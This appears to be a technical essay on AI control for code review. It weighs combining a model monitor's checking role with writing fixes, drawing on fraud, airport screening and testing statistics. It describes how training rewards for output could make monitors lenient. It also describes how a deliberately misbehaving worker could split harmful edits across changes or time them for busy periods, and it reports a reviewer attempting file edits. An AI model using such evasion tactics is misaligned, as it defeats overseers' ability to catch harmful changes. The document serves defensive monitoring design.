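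Reviewing a sample of work afterwards is a good way to catch someone who repeatedly does the same wrong thing. Leeson hid losses for more than two years, and an outsider who checked the Singapore records even occasionally would probably have exposed him. But sampling gives little protection against a single harmful act, such as deleting a database, and none if the damage can't be undone.

In 1996 the US Federal Reserve advised banks to make employees in sensitive posts take at least two consecutive weeks away each year, with someone else doing their work. Many frauds need constant attention to stay hidden, so a substitute may come across them. Rotating work this way also spreads knowledge of the system, although the substitute will probably be slower and make more honest mistakes.

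Both methods depend on logs that the person under review can't change. Leeson's reports to London were useless as a check because he decided what went into them. PCI DSS allows one person to hold several roles in a small team if other procedures keep that person accountable, for instance by giving a developer separate accounts for development work and for the live system. Separate accounts leave a clearer record of who did what, though someone could still misuse both.

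### Which reasons apply to a model monitor

For a model, the attention argument applies to what a single call contains. A nurse watching a deeply sedated patient can't also fetch equipment, but if a model is busy with a repair when a new change arrives, the operator can start a second copy. The experiments on models suggest giving the check its own call, but they don't suggest that the model must do nothing else. The conflict at Vermont Yankee would apply only if the operator had a fixed amount of computation and let repairs use up what the checks needed.

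Starting a new conversation also helps a model check its work, because it removes the model's leniency towards its own earlier output. It doesn't remove a misunderstanding that every copy of the model would share. A person who has just walked into the control room has an advantage over a second copy, because they are less likely to share the misunderstanding of the people already there.

Self-interest seems less relevant at first, because a model has no bonus to protect and no colleague to offend. But developers train models by rewarding some results and penalising others, and a model may learn to favour whatever brought the reward. Suppose that in training a monitor loses $c$ points for each false alarm and $l$ points for each miss that someone discovers, and that people discover a share $d$ of its misses. If a change is bad with probability $p$, the monitor does best to flag it when

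$$p > \frac{c}{c+dl}$$

Now suppose that the monitor also earns $b$ points for each change it lets through, because it shares responsibility for finishing the work. Flagging a change gives up those points, so the threshold rises to

$$\frac{c+b}{c+dl}$$

If people discover half of all misses, a dedicated monitor that loses 1 point for each false alarm and 98 for each discovered miss would flag any change with more than a 2% chance of being bad. Adding a reward of 4 points for output would raise that threshold to 10%. If people discover only a tenth of the misses, the threshold is 9% without the reward and 46% with it.

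| Misses discovered in training | Threshold without a reward for output | Threshold with it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 9% | 46% |

In real training, a model may not learn the best strategy for its reward, but the calculation still shows why the pressure is worst for faults that are hard to discover. If $b$ is at least $dl$, the monitor gains nothing by flagging a change, even one that is certainly bad.

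If every change earned the same reward, the operator could correct for it by lowering the threshold on the monitor's scores. But if the monitor earned the reward only for changes it had repaired, it would learn to be lenient towards its own repairs and strict towards everything else, and no single threshold would suit both.

Prompts can create similar pressure without any training. A monitor told to clear forty changes by the end of the day has a reason to pass doubtful ones, and an instruction to "only block if absolutely necessary" adds to the pressure. OpenAI separated its command monitor from the worker partly for this reason, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

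A company that assigns work and checking to different employees usually gives them different goals too. The settlement clerk doesn't earn more when the trader does, and would risk prison by helping to hide a loss. Two copies of one model have separate accounts but the same training. If that training rewarded finished work, both copies will tend to approve changes, and could let the same bad change through without conspiring. Rewarding the monitor only for accurate verdicts, in its training and instructions, therefore matters more than making the monitor and the repairer separate agents.

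Small teams can justify combining roles because they have too few people, but that justification is weaker for AI systems. A two-person company can't easily hire a third engineer, but a second call to a model often costs a few cents. A similar shortage arises only when a trusted model is expensive to run, or when the operator needs two different models but trusts only one.

The people around the monitor do have salaries and careers. The person who chooses its prompt, sets its threshold and decides which of its misses count may also have promised a release by Friday. Barings' reports failed because the trader could decide what to leave out of them. An operator who follows AC-5 would not give control of the monitor's prompt, threshold and logs to the team whose changes it checks.

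## Setting up a combined role and testing it

Suppose the software company now wants its monitor to suggest fixes for the changes it flags. It can build most of the rules from other professions into its review software with little effort. If the monitor gives its verdict before it starts on a fix, work on the fix can't influence the verdict.

### Verdict first, then the fix

The first call to the monitor contains the request, the change and an instruction to score it, and doesn't mention fixes. The software saves the score where the monitor can't alter it, along with the time, the exact version of the change, the model and the prompt. Nobody can start on a fix until the score is saved. If the monitor is an engineer, the editing tools stay locked until the engineer clicks "approve" or "reject".

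Asking for a diagnosis only after a rejection takes almost no effort with a model and a few seconds with a person. However, Farrag points out that nobody has tested it. The expected benefit is inferred from experiments in which a single prompt asked for everything.

Asking for a second verdict might also reduce false alarms. When Farrag sampled a second verdict for 167 false alarms, 28 became acceptances. Before relying on this, the company would have to measure how many correct alarms a second verdict also overturns.

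If the monitor flags a change, a separate call then writes the fix. At the prices used earlier, a fix costs about 5 cents, or 0.1 cents per change reviewed if the monitor flags 2% of them. If the monitor only has to explain its verdict, a follow-up message in the same conversation is cheaper and good enough. The company can also send the explanation to the worker and let it write the fix, which takes less of the trusted model's time.

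The fix should go to whoever wrote the change, not to its reviewers. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani et al., 2025) describes a tool at Meta that turned human reviewers' comments into suggested code. In a randomised trial, reviews took over 5% longer because reviewers were checking the suggestions too. The slowdown disappeared after Meta collapsed the suggestions for reviewers and displayed them only to the person who wrote the change. On a ten-minute review, 5% is half a minute, or about 80 cents of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, which is four times the $0.20 saving in the earlier example.

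Engineers who both check and fix code need separate blocks of time for each. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU similarly lets airport security officers inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over a session. Separate blocks delay checking, since a change that arrives during an hour of fixing waits half an hour on average. Engineers don't need separate blocks for work they can drop at once, such as labelling old changes.

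### Checking the fix

Once the monitor has edited a change, a checker that didn't edit it has to review it from the beginning. At the earlier prices, another model check costs about 4 cents. If only 2% of changes need one, that averages less than a tenth of a cent across all changes. A ten-minute check by an engineer costs about $17.

The simplest way to check the work is to have the same model review it in a fresh conversation. This removes the model's leniency towards its own output, but it will still miss the same kinds of mistakes. Such a review is probably enough when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo, and the project has good tests. Changes to login or payment code need review by a person or a different model.

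*Models should verify each other*, a set of course slides from UT Austin, describes a routine in which one model builds a change and another reviews it. Only the builder may edit the change, and the software saves a copy for each round of review. The reviewer doesn't get the builder's diagnosis, because that would anchor its judgement. It returns numbered findings, and the builder has to answer each one exactly once, for example by fixing the problem or by citing a test that disproves it. The number of rounds is limited, but reaching the limit never counts as approval. If the models still disagree about a serious finding at that point, a person decides.

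The slides are teaching material and report no experiment, but the limit on rounds is sensible. Without it, a builder could keep resubmitting until the reviewer happened to approve.

### Permissions and interruptions

A monitor needs to read the change, the request and the surrounding code, but it doesn't need to edit the project, merge anything or alter its own logs. It can run tests, which often write files, in a disposable copy.

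Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, tested two ways of keeping a reviewer from editing files. They asked each reviewer to change files in throwaway projects. Claude had no writing tools, so it couldn't try. Codex was in read-only mode and tried in all five trials. No project changed, although the log didn't record what had blocked Codex's edits.

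Codex was following a request, so this isn't evidence that reviewers edit files unprompted. But a monitor reads text written by the worker, which could also contain a request to edit. Telling the monitor not to edit is therefore a poor substitute for removing its editing tools, which takes one configuration change.

Alerts about new changes should interrupt work on fixes. If the monitor is a model, the company reserves enough computation for checking changes, so that fixes can't use it up. A person who is interrupted needs time to pick up a half-finished fix again. The company can do without interruptions only if it holds changes for approval and accepts some delay.

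### Reviews that never finished

A combined role involves more calls, and the software has to know whether each one worked. Xu and Chen found three ways in which their own review software counted a failed review as complete:

| What went wrong | How to prevent it |
|---|---|
| The reviewer received only part of its input | Confirm that all the input arrived before accepting a verdict |
| Someone cancelled the review while the reviewer was shutting down | Check for cancellation and timeouts until the process has ended |
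| The reviewer crashed after writing a well-formed verdict | Treat any exit with an error as a failed review |

In the first case, they cut off a 300,000-character input at four points, ranging from 1% of the way through to just before the final character. The old software accepted a clean-looking verdict every time, so it would have let through a change that the reviewer had barely seen.

They found the third fault after they had begun collecting data for another study. The software hadn't recorded how each reviewer process ended, so they couldn't tell which earlier reviews had crashed. They set aside 25 completed records and two pending ones, and started again. They also found that choosing a model in the settings didn't prove which model had run, so they began recording the model name that each tool reported.

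These faults were specific to software Xu develops, and the tests don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. Another company's software will have different faults, but the company can look for them in the same way, by cutting off inputs and crashing reviewers before the system goes live.

When a review fails to produce a verdict, the system should hold the change back until a new review succeeds. This usually adds little cost. In the Django experiment by Shen and colleagues, 15 of 810 reviews ended without a readable verdict, and none of these counted as an approval. Repeating that many reviews would add about 2% to the cost of reviewing.

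### Testing both roles on the same faults

Before the combined role goes live, the company can test the dedicated and combined monitors on the same mix of good changes and changes with planted faults. Each monitor should have the prompts, conversation history and extra jobs it would have in practice. A test on isolated changes could miss harm from combining the roles, because a model's judgement can depend on where the work appears in the conversation.

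The test bugs have to be about as hard to find as real ones. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 45% of Shen and colleagues' wrong patches even at high effort, so a perfect score on simple planted bugs would mean little. Bugs from public projects can also distort the result, because the model may remember the fixes. Opus reproduced 67% of the lines in the official fixes from the issue descriptions alone, not counting lines already in the descriptions. It accepted 71% of wrong patches in reviews where coders judged that it had relied on such memories, compared with 46% in the others. Harder patches could explain that gap, but using bugs from the company's private history avoids the risk that the model remembers the fixes.

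If the two monitors see different faults, the number needed for each is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[r_0(1-r_0)+r_1(1-r_1)]}{(r_0-r_1)^2}$$

where $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the two catch rates. The constants set a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). Telling 95% from 90% takes about 430 faults per monitor.

Giving both monitors the same faults usually reduces this number, because only the faults on which they disagree are informative. The saving depends on how much their misses overlap:

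| Only the combined monitor misses | Only the dedicated monitor misses | Both miss | Faults needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 5% | 155 |
| 6% | 1% | 4% | 220 |
| 7% | 2% | 3% | 280 |
| 9.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 440 |

In the last row, the two monitors' misses are independent, so pairing does not reduce the number of faults needed. The misses of two versions of one model will probably overlap much more. Shen and colleagues' reviews cost at most 12 cents on average, so running 220 faults through both monitors would cost about $53, plus the cost of preparing the faults and checking the good changes.

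People are much more expensive to test. An engineer who reviews the same change twice will remember it, so each fault needs a different engineer in each role, and the engineers swap roles for the next set of faults. With 430 faults per role and ten minutes per review, reviewing the faults alone takes about 143 hours, or about $14,000 at $100 an hour. A small company may only be able to afford a smaller test, which would detect only a large drop.

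#### What the result means

Failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that the combined role is safe. In Shen and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted 33 of 55 wrong patches at medium effort and 27 at high effort. This difference wouldn't be significant in an ordinary test, yet the data were compatible with medium effort accepting 23 percentage points more. A better approach is to choose the largest acceptable drop in monitoring performance in advance and require the whole confidence interval for the drop to lie below it.

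If the two monitors are equally good and disagree on a share $D$ of the faults, showing that the drop is smaller than $\delta$ takes about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2D}{\delta^2}$$

faults. One of the earlier applications of the break-even rule allowed a drop of 1.5 percentage points. With $D$ at 4%, showing that the true drop is smaller would take about 1,400 faults, even with pairing.

A perfect score also leaves some uncertainty. If the monitor misses none of $n$ faults, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is the value of $p$ for which

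$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

A monitor that catches all 300 faults in a test could still plausibly miss about 1% of such faults. If the worst harms require a catch rate of at least 99%, the company needs to test the monitor on about 300 faults of that kind, and the monitor must catch them all.

The test also has to measure false alarms, which requires more items because the rates are low. Telling a 1% false-alarm rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 good changes per monitor without pairing. Real changes are plentiful, but somebody has to check that they are good. Farrag examined 135 supposedly correct programs that at least one model had rejected and found defects in 77.

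Shen and colleagues explain that checking only the changes a monitor rejects would bias the result, because the corrections could only make the monitor look better. They therefore rechecked all 90 labels and changed 11, 8 from wrong to correct and 3 from correct to wrong. If checking every label costs too much, the company can check all the rejected changes and a random sample of the accepted ones.

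To test how the monitor judges its own fixes, the company has to collect fixes the monitor wrote, identify the bad ones with tests and human review, and count how many of those the monitor approved. Planted faults can't be used for this because the monitor didn't write them.

### Why planted faults may not resemble deliberate misconduct

The 1% bound applies only to faults like those in the test. People who plant faults can use only the kinds they think of, and they usually put each one in a single change. A worker that misbehaved on purpose could spread the harmful part over several changes, each with a plausible reason. It could also time its changes for when the monitor is busy with a fix.

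The company can make the test harder by having people who know the monitor's routine write some of the faults. They should plant some during busy periods and pair others with an obvious bug that draws the monitor into writing a fix. If the combined monitor misses many more of these faults than the dedicated one, the company has a strong reason to keep the roles separate. If it doesn't, the result is only mildly reassuring, because the worker may know tricks that the testers don't.

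### Fake threats in airport screening

Airports have used planted faults on a large scale for years. Threat image projection, or TIP, adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a real bag. After the security officer responds, the system shows whether the threat was fake and, if so, displays the bag again without it. A company that plants faulty code needs a similar safeguard that removes the code before it reaches the product, whatever the monitor decides.

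In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million such tests of 728 officers at a European airport over four years. Officers with better TIP scores also did better in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. A score one standard deviation better was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item.

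But officers found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the projected ones. Planted faults may therefore be better for comparing two monitors than for estimating how many real faults either would catch. They suit the choice between a dedicated and a combined role, which depends mostly on the difference between the two, but a minimum catch rate tested with planted faults needs a safety margin.

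#### How many tests each person needs

Buser and colleagues also asked how well a score distinguishes good officers from weaker ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. If a test has reliability $\rho$, making it $k$ times as long raises this to

$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

About 100 projected threats per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. About 200 gives 0.82, roughly the recommended level before a score has consequences for an individual.

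Officers' scores rose and became more alike over the four years, and the number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 grew from 93 to 189. Scores may have risen because officers improved or because they came to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images once the average catch rate approaches 90%.

Projected threats can also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 images, and 34% of the images appeared to contain a visual flaw or an unrealistic scene. This was much more common for threats added to loose items in a tray (65%) than for threats added to a bag (8%).

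The flaws don't seem to ruin the measurement. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 other officers searched the same images. Threats that were badly aligned with the rest of the bag were easier to find, but the researchers estimate that removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The equivalent flaw in code might be a planted line whose style doesn't match the rest of the file.

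#### Whether planting improves detection

Airports also use TIP in the hope that it keeps officers looking. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found some support for this in experiments where students searched for rare letters on a screen. In one experiment, planting extra targets raised the catch rate for the real ones from 68% to 76%, with no significant change in false alarms.

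The benefit was narrow, though. In another experiment, 160 people looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, people got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that planted targets drew people's eyes towards similar shapes without making them search more of the screen. If a company plants only missing permission checks, its engineers may get better at finding those but not anything else.

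*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested planting against spending the same effort on a second reader. In one arrangement, two volunteers read each simulated scan and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one volunteer read each scan, and planted tumours raised the share of scans with a target from 4% to 44%. Planting increased both catches and false alarms, and the researchers found no convincing evidence that it made people better at telling tumours from harmless spots. They didn't recommend a clinical trial. Each experiment had only 14 initial readers, but the result is a reason to treat planting mainly as a way of measuring detection.

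If planting faults makes engineers more alert, their measured catch rate applies only while the planting continues. A model that starts afresh for each check has no memory of earlier faults, so planting them neither helps nor hinders its checking.

Telling people whether a threat was fake also creates a risk. Buser and colleagues warn that officers who see threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no fake threat. Similarly, when an engineer flags a change and learns that nobody planted a fault in it, the engineer should start investigating the change.

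### Signs that the combined role is failing

Planted faults take time to accumulate, so the company also needs signs that it can read from ordinary work. Each of them can have a harmless cause:

| Sign | Harmless cause | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter | Changes are smaller, or the monitor has more practice | Compare changes of similar size, and see whether short reviews miss more planted faults |
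| Flags become rarer as output rises | The worker has improved | Look at the catch rate on planted faults of constant difficulty |
| Misses cluster in busy periods | Busy periods bring harder changes | Plant equally hard faults in busy and quiet periods |
| People later have to undo the monitor's edits | Requirements have changed | Compare with how often they undo the worker's own fixes |

The length of a model's review includes its reasoning. At low effort, Claude Opus 5.5 did no reasoning in 18 of Shen and colleagues' 90 reviews. It approved all 18 patches, 6 of which were wrong. Software can detect reviews without reasoning immediately and repeat them at higher effort.

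Longer reviews can be a bad sign too. At Meta, they showed that reviewers had taken on extra work nobody had meant to give them. A sudden change in either direction is therefore worth investigating.

Misses that cluster in busy periods are the most worrying of these signs, because a worker could exploit them. They are also fairly easy to test for, since the drop in the catch rate may be large. About 72 planted faults in each type of period are enough to distinguish a 95% catch rate in quiet periods from an 80% rate in busy ones.

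### When to return to dedicated monitoring

Before the arrangement begins, the company should write down what would end it and give the decision to end it to somebody who isn't responsible for output. Riz à Porta and colleagues describe a comparable rule at EU airports, where officers whose TIP scores fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again.

Suppose the combined monitor had a catch rate of 95% when the company approved it. The company handles 5,000 changes a month and adds 100 planted faults. It could return to dedicated monitoring after any month with ten or more misses:

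| True catch rate | Chance of ten or more misses in a month |
|---|---|
| 95% | 3% |
| 90% | 55% |
| 85% | 94% |

If the catch rate fell to 90%, this rule would have a 91% chance of ending the combined role within three months. It would also have a 29% chance of ending it at least once in a year when nothing was wrong. That false alarm rate is acceptable because separating the roles needlessly only loses the savings from combining them until the next test, whereas separating them too late could allow a disaster.

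Some events should end the combined role without waiting for the monthly count:

- The combined monitor misses a planted fault from the most harmful category, and the dedicated monitor catches it.
- A harmful change reaches the product, and the record shows that the monitor was busy with a fix or had edited the change itself.
- The logs can't show that the monitor received the whole change and finished its review.
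- The company replaces the worker, the monitor's model or its instructions, since the old test no longer applies.

If missed faults caused the return to a dedicated monitor, that monitor should recheck everything approved since the last satisfactory month. At about 4 cents a check, rechecking 5,000 changes would cost roughly $200. The combined role can resume once it passes the full comparison again, using faults that the developers haven't used to correct the monitor.
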